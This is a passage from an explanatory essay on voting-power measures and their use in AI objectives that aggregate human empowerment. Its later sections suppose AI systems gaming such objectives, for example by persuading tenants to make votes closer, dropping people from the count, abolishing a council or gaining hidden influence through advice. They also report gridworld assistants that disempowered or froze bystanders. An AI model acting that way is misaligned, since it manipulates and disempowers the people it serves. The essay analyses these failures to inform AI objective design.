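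Suppose all three committee members vote yes. The chair is decisive, but the proposal would still pass if only A or only B switched to no. If B switched, A would be decisive and have an efficacy of 1. If A switched, she would be on the losing side and have an efficacy of 0. A's efficacy when all three vote yes is the average of these two values, 1/2.

If all three vote no, the proposal still fails after any one of them switches. A becomes decisive if the chair switches. If B switches, A is on the winning side but has an efficacy of 0, because the only further switch that leaves the outcome unchanged is her own. If A switches, she is on the losing side. Her average efficacy over the three switches is 1/3.

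| Chair, A, B | Outcome | Chair's efficacy | A's efficacy | B's efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | passes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| yes, yes, no | passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no, yes | passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no, yes, no | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no, no, no | fails | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
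| Average | | 5/6 | 17/48 | 17/48 |

The averages in the last row are the members' recursive measures. Their Banzhaf measures are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and the two sets of measures differ only because of the two unanimous patterns.

The recursive measure is one way to answer the objection about votes with more support than they need. For larger groups, its results differ greatly from Chockler and Halpern's. When the tenants approve the roof by 60 to 40, a supporter's efficacy is the chance that she would be among the 51 who remained if nine of the 60 supporters, chosen at random, switched sides. This is 51/60, or 0.85.

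| Vote under simple majority | Could one winning voter have changed it? | Chockler and Halpern | Felsenthal and Machover, yes voters only | Abizadeh and Vetta's efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 to 0 | no | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 60 to 40 | no | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on how many votes the winning side could spare, which is five in the vote of 11 to 0 and nine in the vote of 60 to 40. The other two measures are higher for the tenants because their surplus is a smaller part of the winning side. Somebody who rejects the first premise still has to say how much a surplus vote contributes, and the three measures don't all rank the two votes the same way by how much responsibility each gives a voter.

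Abizadeh and Vetta also defend their recursive measure with conditions that they think any reasonable measure should meet. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) lists five that concern members with a veto. The Banzhaf measure fails four of them, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two and the recursive measure fails none. Under two of the conditions, a bloc that includes members with a veto can have no more power than the sum of what its members had separately. If three people who must all agree merge into a single voter, their total Banzhaf measure rises from 3/4 to 1, while their total recursive measure falls from 5/4 to 1.

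The Banzhaf result may not be a fault. Before the merger, each of the three voters could stop a proposal, but none could pass one alone. The merged voter can do both, so one would expect total control to increase.

### Permanent minorities

Abizadeh thinks the recursive measure also explains why members of a permanent minority, such as French speakers in Canada, have less power than other citizens with the same vote. To measure actual power, we weight each voting pattern by its probability. Suppose A always agrees with the chair, although neither affects the other's vote, and B tosses a coin. A's recursive measure is then 11/24, or about 0.458. If A always disagrees with the chair, it is 0.25. Her chance of being decisive is 0.25 in both cases.

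Ingham and Kolodny doubt that this is a difference in power. They imagine an electorate in which 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 Black voters always vote against it. On the recursive measure, each white voter has an efficacy of about 0.75 and each Black voter has 0. But if a Black voter switched sides, her efficacy would also be about 0.75, and if a white voter switched, his would be 0. The two voters have practically the same options, and differ in which option they want to take.

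Even a measure that gives credit for surplus votes can favour someone who is usually outvoted. In another of Ingham and Kolodny's examples, one of five voters is sometimes in a majority of three and otherwise votes alone against the other four. If she is in the majority 40% of the time, her efficacy is 0.58, averaged over a yes and a no vote with the others' votes held fixed. A voter who is in the majority of four 60% of the time and in the losing pair otherwise has an efficacy of 0.375. The first voter scores higher because her vote is decisive whenever the group is closely divided.

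Permanent minorities may still have grievances. Ingham and Kolodny mention that these minorities never get their way, that the resulting policies may oppress them, and that the majority as a group has more power than the minority as a group.

### Contribution without control

The two assassins both contributed to the victim's death, but neither could have saved him by holding fire. Likewise, a tenant who voted for the roof contributed to its approval but could not have prevented it. The first premise is true if "influence" means control, but false if it means contribution. Basteck and Lojkine report a related argument by Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler, who hold that power is an ability to affect outcomes, not the effect itself.

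Both degree of responsibility and Felsenthal and Machover's measure describe how much a person's vote contributed to a past outcome. The Banzhaf measure gives how likely she is to be able to change the outcome of a future vote. The recursive measure also applies to future votes when we calculate it for all voting patterns, but it predicts her average contribution.

The difference is largest in big electorates. Under simple majority with an odd number n of voters, the efficacies of the winning voters always add up to (n + 1)/2, whatever the margin. Each voter's recursive measure is therefore

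(n + 1)/(2n).

The recursive measure is 2/3 for three voters and slightly more than 1/2 for 1,000,001, while the Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 to about 1 in 1,250. A recursive measure near 1/2 may fairly describe how much a voter contributes, but it would be misleading to tell one person among a million that she has three-quarters as much control as one person among three. The Banzhaf measure, which is the chance of being decisive, is the better measure of how much control someone would lose if she lost her vote.

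### A small chance of a large benefit

A small chance of being decisive can still matter a great deal. A tenant has the same chance of deciding a vote on the colour of the stairwell as a vote on fire doors, if the others toss coins in both, but much more depends on the fire doors. The expected benefit of her vote takes both into account:

expected benefit = chance of being decisive × benefit if she is decisive.

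Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that a voter in the 2008 US presidential election had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. Suppose that the country has 300 million people and that the better candidate's victory would be worth an average of $100 to each of them. The total benefit would be $30 billion, so the expected benefit of one vote would be $500. That is a good return on an hour spent voting for someone who cares about other people as much as herself. If she counts only her own $100, the expected benefit is less than a thousandth of a cent.

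The result does not necessarily shrink as the country grows. When forecasts are uncertain, the chance of being decisive is roughly f(1/2)/n, where f(1/2) is the probability density at an even split. If N people each gain an average of b, then

expected benefit ≈ f(1/2) × b × N/n.

Doubling both the population and the number of voters halves the chance and doubles the total benefit, so the product stays the same.

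One objection is that the chance is far smaller than this average in safe states and in years without a close national race, so the calculation can support voting in one state or year but not in another.

The voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is right with probability r, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the expected benefit must be multiplied by 2r − 1. The $500 falls to $50 when r is 55% and to zero when r is 50%. Below 50%, her vote does more harm than good on average. The $100 is also hard to estimate, because it has to include people whom the better candidate's policies would make worse off.

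A chance of 1 in 60 million can be worth considering when the stakes are high enough. It would be wrong to take that chance of killing everyone in the country for a trivial reason, because doing so would kill five people on average. Some people nevertheless reject the multiplication because they think the chance is too small to matter. Doubts about the size of the chance and the voter's judgement are stronger objections, and they apply more to some voters than to others.

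Wikisum's *Goldman*, an anonymous student summary of an essay in a 2002 collection, attributes to Goldman the view that people earn a kind of moral credit for being partly responsible for the result. On that view, a voter in a safe state could have a reason to vote even if she had practically no chance of changing the outcome.

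## Adding up individual influence in an AI objective

An AI system that protects the influence of several people has to combine their scores into one number, and the simplest way is to add them. Suppose such a system manages a building with three tenants and can choose their voting rule. The totals below follow from the definitions of the measures. Any claim about what the system would do with them is an inference that assumes it maximises the total.

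### Totals for three voters

| Rule | Sum of Banzhaf measures | Sum of Shapley–Shubik indices | Sum of bits if each voter sees only the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1.50 | 1 | 0.57 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | 1.25 | 1 | 0.66 |
| One tenant decides alone | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unanimity | 0.75 | 1 | 0.43 |

A system that maximized the sum of voters' Banzhaf measures would choose simple majority for any odd number of voters. By Penrose's identity, a voter's probability of success is 1/2 + β/2, where β is that voter's Banzhaf measure. Summed over n voters, the average number of people on the winning side is therefore n/2 plus half the sum of the Banzhaf measures. The sum is largest under the rule that puts the most people on the winning side, and simple majority does so in every voting pattern. With three voters, simple majority puts all three on the winning side a quarter of the time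 and two the rest of the time, an average of 2.25, so the sum is 2 × 2.25 − 3, or 1.5. Under a dictator, who always wins while the other two each win half the time, the average is 2 and the sum is 1.

The Shapley–Shubik indices of all voters always add up to 1, so a system that maximised their sum would score a majority vote and a dictatorship equally.

The sum of the voters' empowerment depends on what they can see. If each tenant sees the others' votes, her empowerment averages β bits, so the system would again choose majority rule. If each sees only the outcome, a dictatorship gives the highest total. Majority rule then gives a total of 0.57 bits for three people, 0.52 for five and about 0.46 for a large electorate.

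No rule that treats yes and no alike can exceed the dictator's 1 bit if the votes are independent. To prove this, let X₁, …, Xₙ be fair coin tosses and Y the outcome. The information that all the votes together give about the outcome can be split up by adding one vote at a time:

I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁).

Each vote is independent of the earlier ones, so knowing them cannot reduce what that vote and the outcome reveal about each other. Each term on the right is therefore at least I(Xᵢ; Y), and

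Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) ≤ I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ 1.

Under a rule that treats yes and no alike, I(Xᵢ; Y) is the voter's capacity, so the capacities add up to at most 1 bit. The proof doesn't cover rules that favour one side, such as unanimity, where the capacity can be higher than I(Xᵢ; Y). But for three voters, we can check every rule under which an extra yes never defeats a proposal, and the capacities never add up to more than 1 bit.

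The outcome of a majority vote also carries 1 bit, but much of it depends on combinations of votes rather than on any single vote. So if half of an electorate of one million lost the vote, each remaining voter's outcome-only empowerment would double and the total would stay at about 0.46 bits. The sum of the Banzhaf measures would fall, but only from 798 to 564. A system that maximised summed outcome-only empowerment could halve the electorate without lowering its score, and would raise its score by continuing until one voter was left.

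### Giving more weight to people with little power

Heitzig and Potham do not propose a plain sum. They combine individual scores with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people,

where I is a person's goal-attainment power and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. Each person contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξI). If ξ is 1, the penalty is 2 for someone with −1 bit, 1 for someone with 0 bits and 1/2 for someone with 1 bit, and it approaches 0 as her power grows. The minus sign makes P higher when the penalties are smaller.

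The formula follows from axioms similar to those for individual power. P must not depend on who holds which amount of power, and adding an all-powerful person must not change it. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as the stronger person stays at least as powerful as the weaker one. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

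For three voters and ξ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Rule | P when ζ = 1 | P when ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | −1.00 | −1.42 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | −1.12 | −1.63 |
| Unanimity | −1.26 | −1.50 |
| One tenant decides alone | −1.32 | −2.17 |
| No vote, every proposal fails | −1.58 | −1.58 |

With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham prefer, each tenant has 0.170 bits under majority rule and therefore a penalty of 0.889. The three penalties add up to 2.67, which gives −1.42. If one tenant is a dictator, that tenant has 1 bit and a penalty of 1/2. Whichever outcome the other two want, they get it half the time, so they have −1 bit and a penalty of 2 each. The penalties then add up to 4.5, which gives −2.17.

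The formula therefore ranks majority above dictatorship for both values of ζ. When ζ is 1, majority is the best rule for any odd number of voters and any ξ, because it gives the largest sum of Banzhaf measures and divides that sum equally. Equal division keeps the total penalty lowest because the penalty, (1 + β)^(−ξ), falls less and less steeply as β rises.

When ζ is 2, the fault described earlier returns, and a foregone conclusion can score better than a vote. Abolishing the five-member tenants' council raises P from −2.40 to −2.32. Abolishing the three-member committee in the table also raises P, but not if we include the goal that already holds before the vote, as Heitzig and Potham do. Aversion to inequality doesn't correct the fault, because the landlord treats all the tenants equally.

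The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit of power. If ξ is 1, someone who falls from 1 bit to 0 adds 1/2 to the total penalty. Another person with 1 bit contributes only 1/2 to the total, so no increase in her power can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 paper for this reason. But two other people with 1 bit each could make up for it if both rose above 2 bits. In general, the formula protects one person against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others, so protection against gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

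A single vote in a large electorate has almost none of this protection. Suppose that voting is someone's only influence, that she is decisive one time in 1,250, and that ζ and ξ are both 1. Losing her vote adds 0.0008 to the total penalty. The system could offset that by giving 0.0023 bits to a person who has 1 bit, even if we ignore what the other voters gain. Protecting a person's last bit safeguards private choices, such as whether to open a door, but a vote in a national election gives her less than one bit to begin with.

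Heitzig and Potham mention but don't develop the idea that a system could also score groups by how well their members can attain goals together. This would remove the fault in the tenants' example. Any three or more of the five council members can secure either outcome by voting together, so each such group has 1 bit. If the system counts all 31 possible groups, including single members, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −4.31 with the council and −4.95 without it. The drawbacks are that thirty people can form more than a billion groups, and that a group counts as having power even if its members have never met.

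### An experiment with two people

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant tries to empower somebody else. Three simulated agents (a user, a bystander and the assistant) shared a five-by-five grid containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each received a reward for reaching a goal cell and were then given a new goal. The assistant learned by trial and error to maximise either the user's empowerment or the user's progress towards an inferred goal. The bystander's empowerment played no part in its training.

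Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and compared the bystander's empowerment with her empowerment beside an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the proportion of layouts in which she was less empowered than with the random assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
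| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the loss came from the assistant standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. The percentages don't apply to other settings, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to place the user where boxes could trap her.

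Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment, with equal weights. They used 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering her goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the summed objective, the bystander's empowerment was higher in 52% of these 106 and not significantly different in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers significantly less often.

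Adding the bystander's empowerment thus helped her in about half the cases but left the user worse off. Yang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and say there is no correct answer to whose empowerment should count for more. They also point out that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about votes. Each person's empowerment was measured by how much information her next move gave about her own position three steps later. Two people in different parts of the grid could both have a lot of empowerment, and they came into conflict only when they needed the same passage or the same help, whereas voters all share a single outcome. The experiment also had only two people, so it could not show whether an AI maximizing the sum of their empowerment would sacrifice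 one person for small gains to many.

### Resources and influence

Research on weighted voting showed that a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to her influence. This finding applies to an AI system that allocates resources. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to divide resources equally between two people, unless a person's power rises so steeply with her resources that concentrating them gives a better total. They assume that each person's power depends only on her own resources. This may be roughly true of money, but a person's voting power also depends on the votes others hold.

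Suppose a system had one extra vote to give away in the 1958 Council, [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], where Luxembourg was never decisive. If it gave the vote to Luxembourg, Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure would rise from 0 to 6/32, and France's would rise from 10/32 to 12/32. If it gave the vote to France instead, France's measure would rise to 14/32. Luxembourg's would still rise to 4/32, even though its own weight had not changed, because the other members could now reach exactly 11 votes, one short of the quota.

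This lesson needs few assumptions, since Luxembourg would have had no influence over a majority decision under any model of the other governments' behaviour. Empowerment and goal-attainment power also avoid the mistake when a system calculates them exactly, because both are based on the effects of a person's actions. A system can still make the mistake if it takes a shortcut, such as estimating a person's power from her votes, her money or the number of buttons she can press.

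### The model of other people

The results for large electorates showed how much a voter's influence depends on the way the others are assumed to vote. For an AI objective, the assumption can also determine which decision rule the system chooses. Suppose that it adds up the three tenants' chances of being decisive and expects each of them to vote yes independently with probability p. Under majority rule, a tenant is decisive when the other two disagree, so the sum is

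3 × 2p(1 − p) = 6p(1 − p).

Under a dictatorship, the sum is always 1. Under majority rule, it is above 1 if p is one half, but below 1 if p is above 0.79 or below 0.21. A system with an accurate model of three like-minded tenants could therefore conclude that they have more influence in total if only one of them votes. If the tenants share an unknown leaning, the sum is 1 under both rules.

The gridworld results suggest that an inaccurate model can sometimes do less harm. To calculate the user's empowerment, Yang and colleagues assumed that everyone else moves at random, although the bystander walked towards her goals. They suspect that the assistant that maximised empowerment rarely gained from freezing her because this assumption already allowed for her moving about. The assistant that served the user's inferred goal seems to have treated her movements as interference. Yang and colleagues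 did not test this explanation by changing the model, and the two assistants also had different objectives.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, instead have each agent treat the others' actions as noise that obscures the effect of its own. The agents all adjust how often they would choose each possible action until none could raise its empowerment by changing alone. A person's score then depends on what the others might do to maximise their own empowerment, which may differ from what they actually do.

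Choosing an AI system's model of human behaviour is therefore part of choosing its objective. A system that can influence that model might come to believe that people have power they lack.

### Influence has no fixed total

Under every rule in the first table, the three tenants can bring about either outcome if they all agree, but the sum of their Banzhaf measures varies from rule to rule. The sum therefore doesn't measure how much the tenants control as a group. A lower sum also doesn't mean that everyone has lost influence. When half of an electorate loses the right to vote, the sum falls, but each remaining voter becomes about 41% more likely to be decisive.

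Shah and colleagues found similar effects outside voting. They simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each controlled by an agent that maximised its own empowerment. If one was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the weaker one back. If they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other needed less strength to stand upright.

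In a larger simulation, 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others lined up with one another and gave up the freedom to choose their own direction. The agents followed simple physical rules and were not models of people, but the simulation shows that helping one person can leave a group with less freedom even when every helper succeeds.

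The lesson therefore applies here as a warning that total influence, unlike total money, can change when it passes from one person to another. It doesn't settle how a designer should combine the scores. Heitzig and Potham's formula is one way to combine them, and it rests on judgements about fairness that can't be derived from voting theory.

### Exploiting the measure

Banzhaf's calculations were for courts and lawmakers, who usually could not change how everyone voted. An AI system that maximised people's actual power would look for any way to raise it, including making votes closer. When each of five tenants supports a proposal with probability 0.9, a tenant is decisive in about 5% of votes. If the system talked each tenant down to a probability of 0.5, that figure would rise to 37.5%. The tenants would be more divided, but none would have gained a new right or option.

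Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated flock of 125 agents. When the agents followed ordinary flocking rules, they came to face the same direction and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the average stayed high and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In both cases agreement lowers the score, but the comparison with voters is loose because each agent controlled its own direction and there was no collective decision.

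Using a priori power removes this incentive, because a system that always treats the other voters as fair coins gains nothing by persuading them. Heitzig and Potham's method has the same advantage as long as it averages over a fixed list of goals. It can also detect some losses of power that the Banzhaf measure misses. In the union vote example, the boss's threat leaves the workers' Banzhaf measures unchanged. A behaviour model that included the threat would predict a no vote even from workers who want the union, and their goal-attainment power would fall to 0 when ζ is 1.

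The system could still raise the score in other ways, such as publishing ballots or changing the list of goals. It could also raise P by no longer counting someone, because every person with finite power contributes a positive penalty. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human. A designer would at least have to keep the system from deciding that question itself.

Their main protection against faults in the measure is to maximise it only softly, so that an action that scores one bit higher is 2^b times as likely, where the designer sets b. The drawback is that the system sometimes chooses a lower-scoring action. If b is 5 and it makes a single choice between majority and dictatorship for three tenants, using the scores for ζ = 2, it chooses dictatorship about 7% of the time. They also suggest letting a system pursue some other goal on the condition that it doesn't let total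 human power fall. This constraint would remove the reward for inflating the score, but when ζ is 2 it would still allow the landlord to abolish the five-member council. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are more cautious about their own bound on goal revelation, which they describe as a measurement and not a training signal.

### Where voting theory no longer applies

The standard indices measure influence on one vote at a time, while an AI system would affect people over years. Suppose the three tenants have three unrelated decisions to make. One tenant could make all of them, or each could make one. In any single decision, both arrangements give one person a Banzhaf measure of 1 and the others 0. Over all three, a permanent dictator has 3 bits of goal-attainment power and the others have none, whereas under rotation everyone has 1 bit. With ζ and ξ equal to 1, P is −1.09 for the permanent dictator,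 −0.58 for rotation and 0.17 for majority voting. Even this calculation treats the decisions as separate, but tenants who meet every month can trade support on one issue for support on another, or drop a proposal because they expect to lose.

Many collective choices also can't be reduced to a single yes-or-no question. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should have a say at many stages of developing an AI system. The first decision is whether to build it, which could be a yes-or-no vote. Later decisions concern what data to collect, how to label them and what the system should be trained to do. Different groups may deserve different weight at each stage. Someone with a large Banzhaf measure in the first vote could have little influence over the finished system if others control the later decisions.

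The largest difference is that an AI system may influence the voters whose power it measures. Suppose 101 tenants decide on a proposal by simple majority, and an AI system advises all of them to vote the same way. Each tenant follows the advice one time in ten and otherwise votes as if tossing a coin. The proposal passes about 84% of the time if the system advises yes and about 16% if it advises no. The system has no vote, so its Banzhaf measure is 0, but its advice changes the probability of passing by about 69 percentage points. Each tenant's Banzhaf measure is still 1 in 13, but her actual chance of being decisive has fallen to about 1 in 21.

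Goal-attainment power could reflect part of this change. If the system correctly predicts how tenants respond to its advice, each tenant's score with ζ = 1 falls from 0.110 bits to 0.061. But P includes only human power, so it would omit the influence the system had gained. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective could widen the gap between the power of individual people and that of AI systems. They also note that a prediction used to make decisions can change the behaviour it predicts, a problem that does not arise when the other voters are modelled as coin tosses.
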